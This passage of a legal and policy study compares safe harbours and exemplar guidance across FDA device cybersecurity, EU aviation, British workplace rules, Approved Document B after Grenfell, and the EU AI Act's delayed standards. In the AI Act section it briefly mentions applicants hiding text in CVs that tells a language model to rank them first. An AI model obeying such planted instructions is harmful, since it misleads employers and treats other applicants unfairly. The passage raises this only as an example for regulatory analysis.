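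FDA took 59 months to move the component list from a draft to a final recommendation. That is close to the EU's six-year average for a harmonised standard and more than twice as long as EN 18031 took to draft. Non-binding guidance can evidently be slow to revise if the agency follows a full consultation procedure and has no deadline. Careful manufacturers could act on the drafts, but FDA had marked them as not for implementation.

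By the time the final version came out, Congress had made some of its content compulsory. Section 524B of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers new submissions for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must supply a list of software components and a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale. It must also release patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable flaws, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The duty to patch names no technique or type of attack, so it does not go out of date as a list of them would. Congress also told FDA to review its guidance within two years and periodically afterwards. Won and Shapiro (2023), in *It's the Law Now*, reported that the requirements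 would join FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist on 1 October 2023, after which the agency could turn away an incomplete submission without a full review.

| Date | Document | Main addition | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Premarket guidance | Suggested safeguards and a list of risks considered | None; other approaches allowed with justification |
| December 2016 | Postmarket guidance | Handling of flaws after sale, and conditions for not enforcing a reporting duty | None |
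| March 2023 | Section 524B | Component list, plan for flaws, patches | Binding for new submissions |
| September 2023 | New premarket guidance | Secure development processes, with fuller evidence on design and testing | None |
| June 2025 | Revised guidance | FDA's interpretation of section 524B | None, though the statute it interprets is binding |
| February 2026 | Reissued guidance | References to FDA's new quality rules | None, though the quality rules are binding |

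Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) says the June 2025 version of FDA's cybersecurity guidance added the agency's interpretation of the statute. The latest version, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), is dated 3 February 2026, one day after a new regulation made the international quality standard ISO 13485 compulsory for device manufacturers. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that FDA used the Level 2 procedure for minor changes and mainly replaced references to the old rules. FDA can therefore update a document at very short notice when the change is uncontroversial.

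A manufacturer's freedom to depart from this guidance has narrowed since 2014. It can no longer argue that a component list is unnecessary, because the statute requires one. It can still choose how to develop secure software, and the 2026 guidance names several frameworks it could adopt, including some from outside medicine. FDA also interprets the statute, and considers any device with a USB port able to connect to the internet, whether or not the manufacturer intends this. That interpretation is not binding, but a company that disagrees would have to risk a refusal to test it. CHIME's *FDA Final Guidance on Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Cheat Sheet*, from an association of health technology executives, said that FDA would reject submissions lacking the requirements "outlined in this final guidance", which shows how easily readers confuse recommendations with statutory duties. There appears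 to be no published count of manufacturers who took another approach and succeeded.

The 2026 guidance has two features that help it cope with new risks. First, it recommends that manufacturers identify and address the flaws in a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintains the catalogue and can add to it without any revision of FDA's text. Second, the guidance describes how reviewers would treat a newly identified threat. In its example, software that runs the alarms at a nursing station lacks the encryption needed against such a threat. FDA asks for more data, and if the answer is inadequate it would likely find that the software is not substantially equivalent to its predicate, which keeps it off the market. FDA can therefore enforce the residual duty at review even if the manufacturer has followed every document. An official still has to notice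 the threat, but FDA can act before a committee has added it to a standard.

Section 524B imposes duties only on manufacturers that make a new submission for permission to sell a device, so it does not cover an old monitor that its maker never changes. Other laws can sometimes fill the gap. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle US government allegations that it had sold agencies systems with security flaws and falsely represented that its software met cybersecurity standards. The settlement did not establish liability, but it gives other manufacturers a reason to check their cybersecurity claims before making them.

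### Lohr and Riegel

A device's route to market also affects whether an injured patient can sue its maker. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, states may not impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements that apply to it. The Supreme Court has had to decide when a lawsuit amounts to such a requirement.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, allegedly because of a defective wire that FDA had cleared under section 510(k). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let her lawsuit proceed, reasoning that clearance establishes that a device is equivalent to an older one but does not require it to have any particular design. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for premarket approval.

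*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter with premarket approval that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after a doctor inflated it beyond the pressure stated on its label. The Court held that federal law barred the claims that its design and labelling were unsafe. FDA had weighed that particular catheter's risks against its benefits and forbidden the manufacturer to change the design without permission, so a jury that demanded a safer catheter would be imposing an additional requirement. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke FDA's requirements and state law imposes a matching duty, but such claims are often hard to plead and prove.

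These decisions fit Geistfeld's argument that compliance deserves more weight where the regulator has considered the full range of risks. They also confine the strongest protection to devices with premarket approval. According to figures in the *Riegel* judgment, FDA gave that approval to 32 devices in 2005 and cleared 3,148, so about 1% gained the protection. Cleared devices mostly lack it, though an exception can arise where FDA has issued a specific rule for a type of device, as it did for warnings on tampons. Clearance may not even count as evidence of care. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a $2 million verdict over a surgical mesh made by C. R. Bard, although the trial judge had not let the jury hear that the mesh had gone through the 510(k) process.

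The weakness of *Riegel* is that knowledge of a device's risks can change after approval. In *McMullen v. Medtronic* (2005), an earlier appeal about another approved device, a patient argued that the company should have warned sooner about a danger it discovered after approval. The court rejected the claim because federal rules allowed, but did not require, the company to add a warning before FDA approved the change. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to FDA, which can withdraw an approval, so protection after approval depends heavily on how quickly the agency acts on the reports. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter in *Riegel*, argued that Congress had not meant to take away patients' claims in a law passed to protect them.

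### The EU's shortage of cited standards

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, relies on the presumption of conformity used across EU product law. Article 8 extends it to the manufacturer's own processes, such as risk management and monitoring after sale. For most of the regulation's life, though, few cited standards have been available to support the presumption. The Commission had cited well over two hundred standards under the main directive that the regulation replaced, but those citations did not carry over. It cited the first five under the new regulation in July 2021, and by the end of 2024 the list had fewer than thirty. FDA's database, by contrast, has well over a thousand recognised standards.

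Article 9 also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are more binding than standards. A manufacturer must follow them unless it can justify a solution that is at least as safe and effective. The Commission has rarely used this power. One example is its 2022 specifications for products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and skin fillers.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they reduce risks, and to develop software in accordance with it. This residual duty changes as knowledge advances. If a new edition of a security standard covers a new kind of attack, a notified body can ask why the manufacturer still uses the old one, whether or not the Commission has cited either edition. A manufacturer that relies on a cited but outdated standard could answer that the presumption still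 protects it. The regulation does not clearly settle that conflict, but it seldom arises because so few standards are cited.

Non-binding guidance fills much of the gap. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of experts from the member states, has published more than a hundred documents, including one on cybersecurity in December 2019. Each states that it is not legally binding, but the regulation obliges notified bodies to take guidance into consideration, so a manufacturer that departs from it should expect questions, as it would at FDA. The EU thus formally has a safe harbour, but in practice its system is closer to one of exemplars. FDA notes in its 2020 guidance that the US and the EU use many of the same international standards. A manufacturer can therefore often prepare one set of tests for both regulators, though only FDA gives it a legal benefit for each test.

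### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer of AI software may want to retrain its product several times a year, but a significant change to a device ordinarily requires a new 510(k) submission or a supplement to its approval. The December 2022 law that added section 524B also allowed FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission or supplement.

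FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, FDA might have cleared software that flags possible strokes on brain scans from one make of scanner. The plan might allow the company to retrain the software on scans from two other makes and release the new version only if it detects at least 90% of strokes in a fresh set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. The company would need a new review if it wanted the software to detect tumours as well.

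The guidance is non-binding, but the plan binds the manufacturer once FDA has authorised it. The test and pass mark are specific to one product, which makes the plan harder to satisfy by rote than a general standard. The plan can shorten the wait for improvements that the manufacturer foresaw, but it does nothing for a danger that nobody foresaw. It may even lead a company to favour planned changes, because an unplanned fix for a new problem can require a full submission. FDA's policy on security patches removes that obstacle only for those patches.

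A regulator could use similar plans for frontier models, setting the tests each new version must pass before release. Because it would have to choose those tests before knowing what the new version could do, it would also need a way to reopen the plan when a model showed an unexpected ability.

Lawsuits over these plans could raise a question that *Riegel* left open. If a device with premarket approval injures someone after a change made under its plan, the manufacturer will argue that FDA approved the change by approving the plan, and the patient will reply that FDA never examined the version that caused the harm. No court appears to have ruled on this, and a case may not arise for some time because nearly all AI devices have reached the market by routes other than premarket approval.

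## Aviation, workplace and building safety: both designs in one regime

FDA's recognised standards and its guidance are separate documents, so a manufacturer can easily tell which carries a legal benefit. Aviation regulators in Europe and workplace regulators in Britain print text that carries a legal benefit beside text that does not, sometimes on the same page. British building control relied on a document that was optional in law, and the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 led to an unusually thorough investigation of how the industry had used it.

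### Aviation: acceptable and alternative means

EU air safety law has three levels, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*. The European Parliament and the Council adopt a binding basic regulation, the Commission adopts binding implementing rules, and EASA adopts non-binding acceptable means of compliance and guidance material.

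For example, the implementing rules require an airline to have a management system with clear lines of responsibility for safety. The acceptable means of compliance for larger airlines is to appoint a safety manager and a safety review board. The guidance material adds that the airline may also set up a safety action group to support the board. EASA prints the two kinds of text together in different colours.

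An airline that follows the acceptable means of compliance is presumed to comply with the law, and national authorities have to recognise it as complying, so the acceptable means are a safe harbour. Guidance material brings no such presumption, so it is an exemplar.

An airline that uses another method, such as dividing the safety manager's work among several directors, loses the presumption of compliance, and the burden of proof "rests fully with you", according to EASA's *Why should I follow an AMC?*. Britain kept the EU's rules when it left. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.GEN.120 Means of compliance*, an operator that needs a certificate must send the authority a full description of its alternative, with an assessment showing that it meets the rules. The operator may not use the method until the authority approves it.

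The assessment has a weakness when knowledge is changing. CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.120(a) Means of compliance* calls for a documented risk assessment showing a level of safety equivalent to that of the published method. This compares the alternative with the published method and not directly with the duty behind it. If the published method is out of date, an equally outdated alternative can pass, while a much better one still has to wait for approval.

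Approval covers only the airline that applied. According to EASA's *What are alternative means of compliance (AltMoC)?*, another airline must get its own approval to use the same method. EASA also publishes a list of the alternatives that national authorities have reported to it. The list is in effect a set of exemplars, because anyone may copy an entry but doing so creates no presumption of compliance. It is also a public record of firms that persuaded a regulator to accept a departure from the standard method. FDA does not appear to offer such a record for its guidance.

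The presumption was once stronger on paper. Under the EU's 2012 aircrew rules, reproduced in EASA's *ARA.GEN.115 Oversight documentation*, the requirements "are met" when a firm complies with the acceptable means. The later wording in the CAA's *ARO.GEN.120 Means of compliance* omits that sentence and provides that firms "may" use the acceptable means to establish compliance. An authority probably now has a little more room to question an airline that has followed the acceptable means.

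Separate binding rules cover dangers that the text doesn't address. An airline must identify the hazards in its own operations, manage the risks, and carry out any urgent safety measures an authority orders. Airlines and authorities can therefore act on a newly discovered danger before the text is amended. This works partly because airlines report incidents, inspectors keep visiting them, and an airline that loses its certificate cannot fly.

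Amendments are also fairly frequent. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM)* lists a fifteenth amendment, in July 2026, to the aircrew texts that the agency first issued in 2012. That is about one a year, though each amendment changes only some paragraphs and others may stand for a decade. EASA can amend these texts this often partly because it does not need a vote by legislators.

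EASA is now bringing AI into the same system. In response to the EU's AI Act, it has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

### Approved codes in British workplaces

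British employers must protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this duty in most workplaces, publishes both approved codes of practice and ordinary guidance.

Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, failing to follow an approved code is not in itself an offence. But if prosecutors prove that a defendant did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the matter as proved unless the defendant shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

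Suppose a hotel's showers could spread legionella, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The approved code expects a written scheme for controlling the risk. HSE's separate technical guidance recommends that hot water reach the taps at 50°C within a minute. If the hotel has no written scheme, section 17 requires it to show that it controlled the bacteria anyway. If it has a scheme but runs its water at 45°C and relies on a disinfectant instead, it has departed only from guidance, and section 17 does not apply.

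The difference is smaller than it looks, because section 40 of the same Act already requires a defendant who claims to have done everything reasonably practicable to prove it. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that prosecutors need not identify the precise failings that led to an accident. The hotel would therefore carry much of the burden in either case. The code mainly adds a specific precaution whose absence the hotel has to explain.

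Section 17 makes departing from the code harder to defend, but it is not a safe harbour, because an employer gains no statutory protection by following the code. HSE does assure employers, in the introductions to its codes, that if they follow the code they will be doing enough on the specific matters it covers. It gives a looser version of this assurance in its guidance.

Because the rule is one-sided, an approved code can get a laggard to act by raising its chance of conviction and, unlike a safe harbour, does not make it legally safer to ignore unlisted risks. But it depends on inspectors finding and prosecuting offenders, so it has the least effect where enforcement is weak. HSE's assurances also restore some of the comfort that Parliament left out, though only for the matters a code covers.

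Approved codes are harder to revise than guidance, because HSE must consult and obtain a minister's consent. In 2013 it moved most of its technical detail on legionella out of the code and into guidance, much as NIST keeps its examples outside the core of its cybersecurity framework. It went further in construction, where, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), approved codes supported the safety regulations of 1994 and 2007 but HSE published only guidance for those of 2015. It is hard to tell how dropping the code affected accidents, because the 2015 regulations also changed who was responsible for safety during design.

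### Approved Document B before the fire

England's building regulations are very broad. Under Requirement B4, for example, external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. The government publishes approved documents to explain how builders can meet such requirements, and Approved Document B covers fire.

Approved Document B gets its legal weight from section 7 of the *Building Act 1984*. Failing to follow an approved document does not in itself make anyone liable. In a case about an alleged breach of the regulations, the party alleging it can use the failure as "tending to establish liability", and a builder can use compliance as "tending to negative liability". Neither shifts the burden of proof, whereas section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* does. Approved Document B was therefore an exemplar in law, and a builder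 who followed it could still be in breach.

For buildings with a storey at 18 metres or higher, the document described two ways to satisfy B4. A designer could choose materials with specified ratings for each part of the wall, or test the whole wall system at full scale. Under the first option, the outer surface needed a Class 0 rating, a British measure of how a surface behaves in a fire, and the insulation had to be of limited combustibility.

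Grenfell Tower was a concrete block of flats in west London. Between 2012 and 2016 its managers had it covered in new insulation and aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The surface of such a panel can meet Class 0 even though its core is dangerous. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire reached the cladding and spread over the building within hours, killing 72 people. The inquiry concluded that the choice of panels was the main reason the fire spread so quickly.

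The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that neither make of insulation on the tower complied with the document, so the case is not a clean example of people following bad guidance. Most of the witnesses who spoke about the design either thought they had used the first option or did not know which they had used. The Inquiry also found some outright dishonesty, mainly among manufacturers. A designer who had merely followed the document would have had to choose different insulation, though not necessarily different panels.

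Even after the fire, experts disagreed about what the guidance covered. In *Building a Safer Future*, an interim review for the government in December 2017, the engineer Hackitt wrote that panels on many other towers did not meet the guidance on limited combustibility. The inquiry rejected that interpretation for panel cores, because the relevant paragraph concerned insulation. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act is likely to produce similar disputes.

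### How the guidance became the whole duty

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that construction professionals routinely treated Approved Document B as a definitive statement of what the law required. Many believed that a Class 0 panel was safe on any building. Others assumed that a wall system that passed the full-scale test would always satisfy requirement B4. The inquiry thought this reading was inevitable when the government wrote prescriptive guidance without clearly warning that following it might not be enough. Many professionals were uncomfortable with the broad language of the requirements and wanted to be told what was expected. Many also lacked the competence to work out from that language which materials to use.

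Building control did little to correct them. A local authority normally had five weeks to decide on plans, and had to pass them unless they were defective or showed a breach. It usually consulted the fire authority only about escape routes and access for firefighters, so the people who knew most about fire usually did not review the walls. If the local authority discovered a breach later, it had a year from completion to order the owner to remove the work.

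The most serious gap was in the document's assumptions. Its advice on escape assumed that each flat was a sealed concrete box, so residents elsewhere in the building could safely stay put. Wrapping a tower in combustible material lets fire spread between flats on the outside. The inquiry called the failure to appreciate this a fundamental flaw in the guidance, and found that apparently none of the witnesses except the experts had recognised it. Those who missed it included officials and staff of the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which had developed the criteria for the full-scale test. The Commission's reviewers caught weak clauses in EN 18031, but here a regulator and its technical advisers missed for years that a basic assumption no longer held.

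The government had warnings about the cladding itself. The inquiry's first volume traces them back to a fire at Knowsley Heights, near Liverpool, in 1991. In December 1999 a parliamentary committee urged the government not to wait for a fatal fire before acting, and recommended replacing Class 0 with the full-scale test. In 2001 aluminium panels with polyethylene cores burned violently in a government test, but the department never published the results. By 2016 the department was well aware of the risk, yet Class 0 was still in the guidance at the time of the Grenfell fire.

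The update lag was at least 17 and a half years, counted from the committee's report. The delays in the Heartland theft and FDA's component list were also long, but much shorter than this. Legal protection can't explain much of the lag, since section 7 gave builders only a piece of evidence in their favour. The department was free to revise its guidance but didn't.

Other bodies gave better guidance. BRE warned in 2013 that such panels could carry fire up the outside of a building once they caught fire. In June 2014 the Building Control Alliance, which represented building inspectors, explained that a material with a good surface rating can still burn. One of its recommended options was to use materials of limited combustibility throughout the cladding. So better exemplars were available while the refurbishment was under way, but Approved Document B still gave designers and inspectors an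 official text to rely on. Publishing several exemplars should make copying harder, but it will not help much if only one of them carries the government's name.

### The inquiry's recommendations and the response

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended a complete overhaul of Approved Document B, with revision every year, or more often if necessary. It said each section should warn that following the guidance will not necessarily mean complying with the law. It also wanted the document drafted conservatively, so that people who follow it can be highly confident of meeting the requirements.

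The last two proposals are in tension, because the safer the text becomes, the more reasonable it is for a designer to ignore the warning. They are compatible if the warning is aimed at unusual buildings and the conservative text at ordinary ones, but then designers need to know which kind they are designing. The inquiry addressed this with recommendations on the training and regulation of fire engineers.

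The government acted on materials well before it acted on the general problem. By the time the inquiry reported in September 2024, ministers had banned metal composite panels with unmodified polyethylene cores on buildings of any height, and most combustible materials in the external walls of buildings over 18 metres. They had also introduced stricter approval for higher-risk buildings, and Parliament had given councils ten years instead of one to order the removal of unlawful work. A bill introduced in October 2026 would add criminal penalties for people who obstruct the removal of dangerous cladding, according to Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*.

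Revising the optional guidance has taken much longer than imposing binding bans on particular materials, although the government has amended the guidance several times since 2017. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists the recommended warning as still in progress. A consultation on the next changes drew more than 500 responses before it closed on 1 July, and the Building Safety Regulator, the new body in charge, expects to make recommendations by March 2027. The target date for the changes to take effect is 2 September 2029, more than twelve years after the fire.

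The regulator has, however, found one gap before a disaster exposed it. Builders are starting to use engineered timber in taller buildings, but Approved Document B's fire-resistance ratings assume that the structure will not fuel the fire. The Building Safety Regulator's *Review of Approved Document B* (2026) therefore proposes a height threshold above which the guidance should not be used for buildings with combustible structures. This is better evidence than EN 18031 that officials can notice an omission, though they had ten research projects and the experience of Grenfell to draw on.

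A height threshold is also useful in a safe harbour because anyone can measure a building. An AI standard could similarly stop applying to models above a stated capability, if regulators could find a measure as hard to dispute.

### Optional in law and optional in practice

The five kinds of document differ both in what a firm risks by departing from them and in when somebody examines the departure.

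| Document | Benefit of following it | Consequence of departing from it | Who examines the departure, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA acceptable means of compliance | Presumption of compliance | Firm must prove that its method meets the rules | Aviation authority, usually beforehand |
| EASA guidance material | No presumption | None specified | Inspectors, during normal oversight |
| HSE approved code | HSE's assurance on the matters covered | Firm must prove compliance by other means | Criminal court, afterwards |
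| HSE guidance | HSE's looser assurance | None specified | Inspectors or a court, usually afterwards |
| Approved Document | Evidence for the firm | Evidence against the firm | Building control beforehand, a court afterwards |

Judging by the table, approved documents should have been easier to depart from than EASA's acceptable means of compliance. But builders treated Approved Document B as the law, while airlines have obtained approval for enough alternatives that EASA keeps a list of them. A document's legal weight is evidently a poor guide to whether people treat it as optional.

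Part of the explanation is how often a firm can use an alternative it has paid for. An airline employs safety specialists, deals with the same authority for years and can use an approved method on every flight. A designer who devises an unusual wall may use it on only one building, for a fixed fee, and must persuade an inspector who has five weeks to decide and may not be able to assess it. Kaplow argues that detailed rules are worth their cost when many people face the same question, and the same reasoning applies to alternatives to those rules.

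The National Fire Chiefs Council, which represents the leaders of Britain's fire services, makes a similar point about skills and checks. Its *Building Regulations and Guidance Position Statement* defends the freedom to meet the regulations by routes other than those in the guidance, but only if the guidance is up to date, people are competent and someone independent is checking. None of these conditions held at Grenfell. Frontier AI developers are far more capable of devising their own methods than the average building designer, so they have less need to copy an exemplar. But if an official must approve a model before release, developers may copy the exemplar anyway to avoid delay, as medical device makers have reason to do with the FDA's guidance.

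The habit of treating guidance as binding can also outlast a disaster. In a 2026 timeline for its members, the contractors' trade body Build UK wrote that applications for new residential buildings above 18 metres "must meet the guidance" in Approved Document B, including on second staircases. A contractor who reads this will not spend much time on other ways to comply. Following the guidance makes buildings safer here, so a regulator might be content with the misunderstanding.

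The more important misunderstanding is that following a document is enough. Telling firms they may use another method does not correct it, because a firm that copies the text has no interest in other methods. Courts can correct it, but they need suitable cases. In *Martlet Homes v Mulalley* (2022), the High Court held a contractor liable for combustible cladding on tower blocks in Gosport, and did not accept that other designers' similar choices excused the contractor. But the court also found that the cladding fell short of the guidance. There appears to be no reported case in which a builder followed Approved Document B in full and still lost over the fire safety of an external wall, so builders have had little reason to fear that their duty goes further than the document.

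## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules and their delayed standards

In mid-2026, companies selling AI that EU law classifies as high-risk were weeks away from facing broad legal duties, but the standards bodies had finished only one of the documents meant to explain those duties. EU legislators postponed the duties.

The duties come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. An AI system is high-risk under the Act in two situations. The first is when it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and some forms of facial recognition. The second is when it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under one of the older product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system and sells it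 under its own name.

### How Articles 40 to 42 extend the presumption

The Act requires software that ranks job applications to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, and its other requirements are about as broad. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, which its *General FAQ* lists.

| Area | Article of the Act | What the company must be able to show |
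|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | It looked for harms such as unfair rejections and reduced them |
| Datasets | 10 | Its data suit the applicants whom the software will rank |
| Logging | 12 | The software keeps records that help to trace a bad result |
| Information for users | 13 | Employers know what the software cannot do |
| Human oversight | 14 | A recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking |
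| Accuracy | 15 | The rankings are accurate enough for hiring |
| Robustness | 15 | Odd layouts and spelling mistakes do not upset the rankings |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Applicants cannot easily manipulate the software |
| Quality management | 17 | It has procedures for all of this, including after the sale |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Somebody checked the system properly before the sale |

Article 40 gives high-risk AI systems the same presumption of conformity as radios and toys, again limited to what the cited standard covers. A regulator that suspects that the software marks women down must therefore show either that the software does not meet the standard or that the standard does not meet the law's requirements.

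Each cited standard comes with an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements. This should settle some disputes about what a standard covers, but probably not the hard ones. For example, some job applicants hide text in their CVs telling a language model to rank them first. Suppose the annex matches Article 15 to a clause on security testing that lists several attacks but not this one. The provider of a CV-screening system will argue that the standard covers Article 15, and the regulator will argue that it does not cover this attack.

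The Act also contains a residual duty. Under Article 9, providers must keep looking for risks throughout a system's life and consider what they learn from monitoring it after the sale. Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a compliant system still endangers people, it must make the provider deal with the danger. The Radio Equipment Directive has a similar rule.

Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or neglect fundamental rights. These carry the same presumption but, as with medical devices, a provider that departs from them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether a standard is late because it is technically complex. Complexity is nearly always a plausible explanation in AI, which may be why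 the Commission had not used the power by July 2026.

Under one of the narrower presumptions in Article 42, the law presumes that a company has met one of the data requirements if it trained and tested its software on data reflecting the place and setting where employers will use it. This presumption depends on a fact about the product, not on a document that could go out of date. The company still has a separate duty to look for bias, which matters because accurate records of past hiring can reflect discrimination.

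A certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can also support a presumption that a system meets the AI Act's security requirements. In 2026 legislators added a rule that systems satisfying the Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with those requirements, under certain conditions. According to the recitals, the rule applies only to the extent that the provider's declaration covers the requirements. That limit matters because ordinary software security does not deal with attacks on a model's training data.

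### Complying without a standard

A provider can comply without any standard, but it must then describe in detail in its technical file how it met each requirement. Any further obligations in that case depend on the type of system.

Providers of hiring software, and of almost everything else in Annex III, assess their own systems whether or not a standard exists. But providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may do so only if they have applied cited standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system.

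The rule for products is stricter still. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed cited standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI. A toy maker that has applied standards for every requirement except human oversight would therefore need an outside assessment.

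Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers at Télécom Paris, argue that harmonised standards, though voluntary, make other ways of complying more burdensome. They are clearly right about biometric systems and products. A provider of hiring software that does not follow the standards needs a longer file and is in a weaker position if a regulator investigates. This is a much smaller burden than paying a notified body, but it may still make the standards effectively compulsory for a small firm without lawyers.

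The Act offers another route that might have suited unusual designs, the regulatory sandbox, in which a provider develops and tests its system under an authority's supervision before sale. But Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that leaving a sandbox successfully brings no presumption of conformity, and suggests that this may put firms off. A company therefore gets less protection from months of supervised testing than from following a harmonised standard without any outside review.

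Critics also warn that providers will look for the least demanding way to comply. This is hard to prevent with AI because the standards are difficult to write. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, attribute the difficulty partly to AI systems producing different outputs from the same input, to their dependence on data and to immature evaluation methods. It is much harder for a committee to agree how often software may wrongly reject a good job applicant than to agree on a maximum leakage current for an infusion pump, because the acceptable error rate depends on the job, the applicants and the alternative to using the software.

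If a standard sets a pass mark, providers have a reason to aim for exactly that. If it leaves the pass mark to them, they can choose a lenient one and keep the presumption of conformity as long as they document the choice. The FDA asks for test results when a standard leaves the pass mark open. Article 40 has no such rule, so the Commission would have to catch the problem when deciding whether to cite the standard.

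### More than three years for the first standard

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission formally requested standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final text became law, and expected delivery in 2025. It later revised the request to match the adopted Act. In June 2025, according to JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act*, the two bodies were aiming for the end of that year. They missed this target too. By November 2025 the committee's advisory group expected only a few standards by mid-2026, and several not before late 2026 or 2027.

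EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be completed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The process took about 41 months from the request, a year longer than for EN 18031. The Act's original timetable was unrealistic for the standard-setting system it relied on.

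CEN-CENELEC said work on risk management, cybersecurity and logging was still to come, and the Commission does not appear to have cited a second standard for the Act since. Providers therefore have a cited standard for organising their company but none for the accuracy or robustness of their product.

EN 18286 is also the kind of standard most open to checkbox safety. It covers governance, documentation and control of the system over its life, but a firm with excellent testing procedures can still choose poor tests. The FDA considers the risk-management standard ISO 14971 too general for a declaration of conformity to suffice on its own, and the same objection applies to EN 18286. To its credit, the Commission did not simply accept the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because its aims and definitions do not match the Act's.

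There is also some doubt about whether the citation of EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality-management system. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements on the AI system itself, which the revised request describes as Articles 9 to 15, and Article 17 is in a different part of the chapter. Legislators seem to have assumed that the presumption covers Article 17, because a paragraph they added in 2026 refers to a presumption for both parts, but they left the main sentence unchanged. A provider that follows EN 18286 is very unlikely to have trouble with an authority over this, though a court might read the wording more literally.

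The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how it reviews AI standards and how open and inclusive the process is. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the standards. The consumer group ANEC took part in the work on EN 18286 from the beginning, so industry did not write it alone.

### A start date that depended on standards

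On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the timetable. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the rules would have started a fixed period after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final date in case they never were. The legislators dropped this mechanism and kept only the final dates.

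| Systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, and by 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, took effect on 27 July, six days before the first set of rules would have applied. Its recitals attribute the postponement to the late standards, common specifications and guidance, and to member states' delay in setting up authorities.

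The proposal's floating date would have given many of the experts who write standards an incentive to work slowly. They work for companies that the Act regulates, and each month they took would have postponed their employers' duties by a month, up to the limit. There is no evidence that anybody slowed the work deliberately, but fixed dates remove the incentive. The rules will now apply in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing, unless legislators postpone them again.

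Business groups disagreed about the mechanism. According to Niestadt, the small-business association SMEunited wanted the start tied to the standards, and two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, called the link "conceptually sound" but objected that it left the dates to the Commission's judgement. It also argued that firms typically need at least 12 months after a standard is cited to build it into their products. For hiring software, that would have meant citation by 2 December 2026, and only EN 18286 appears to have met that date.

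### Whether firms could have complied anyway

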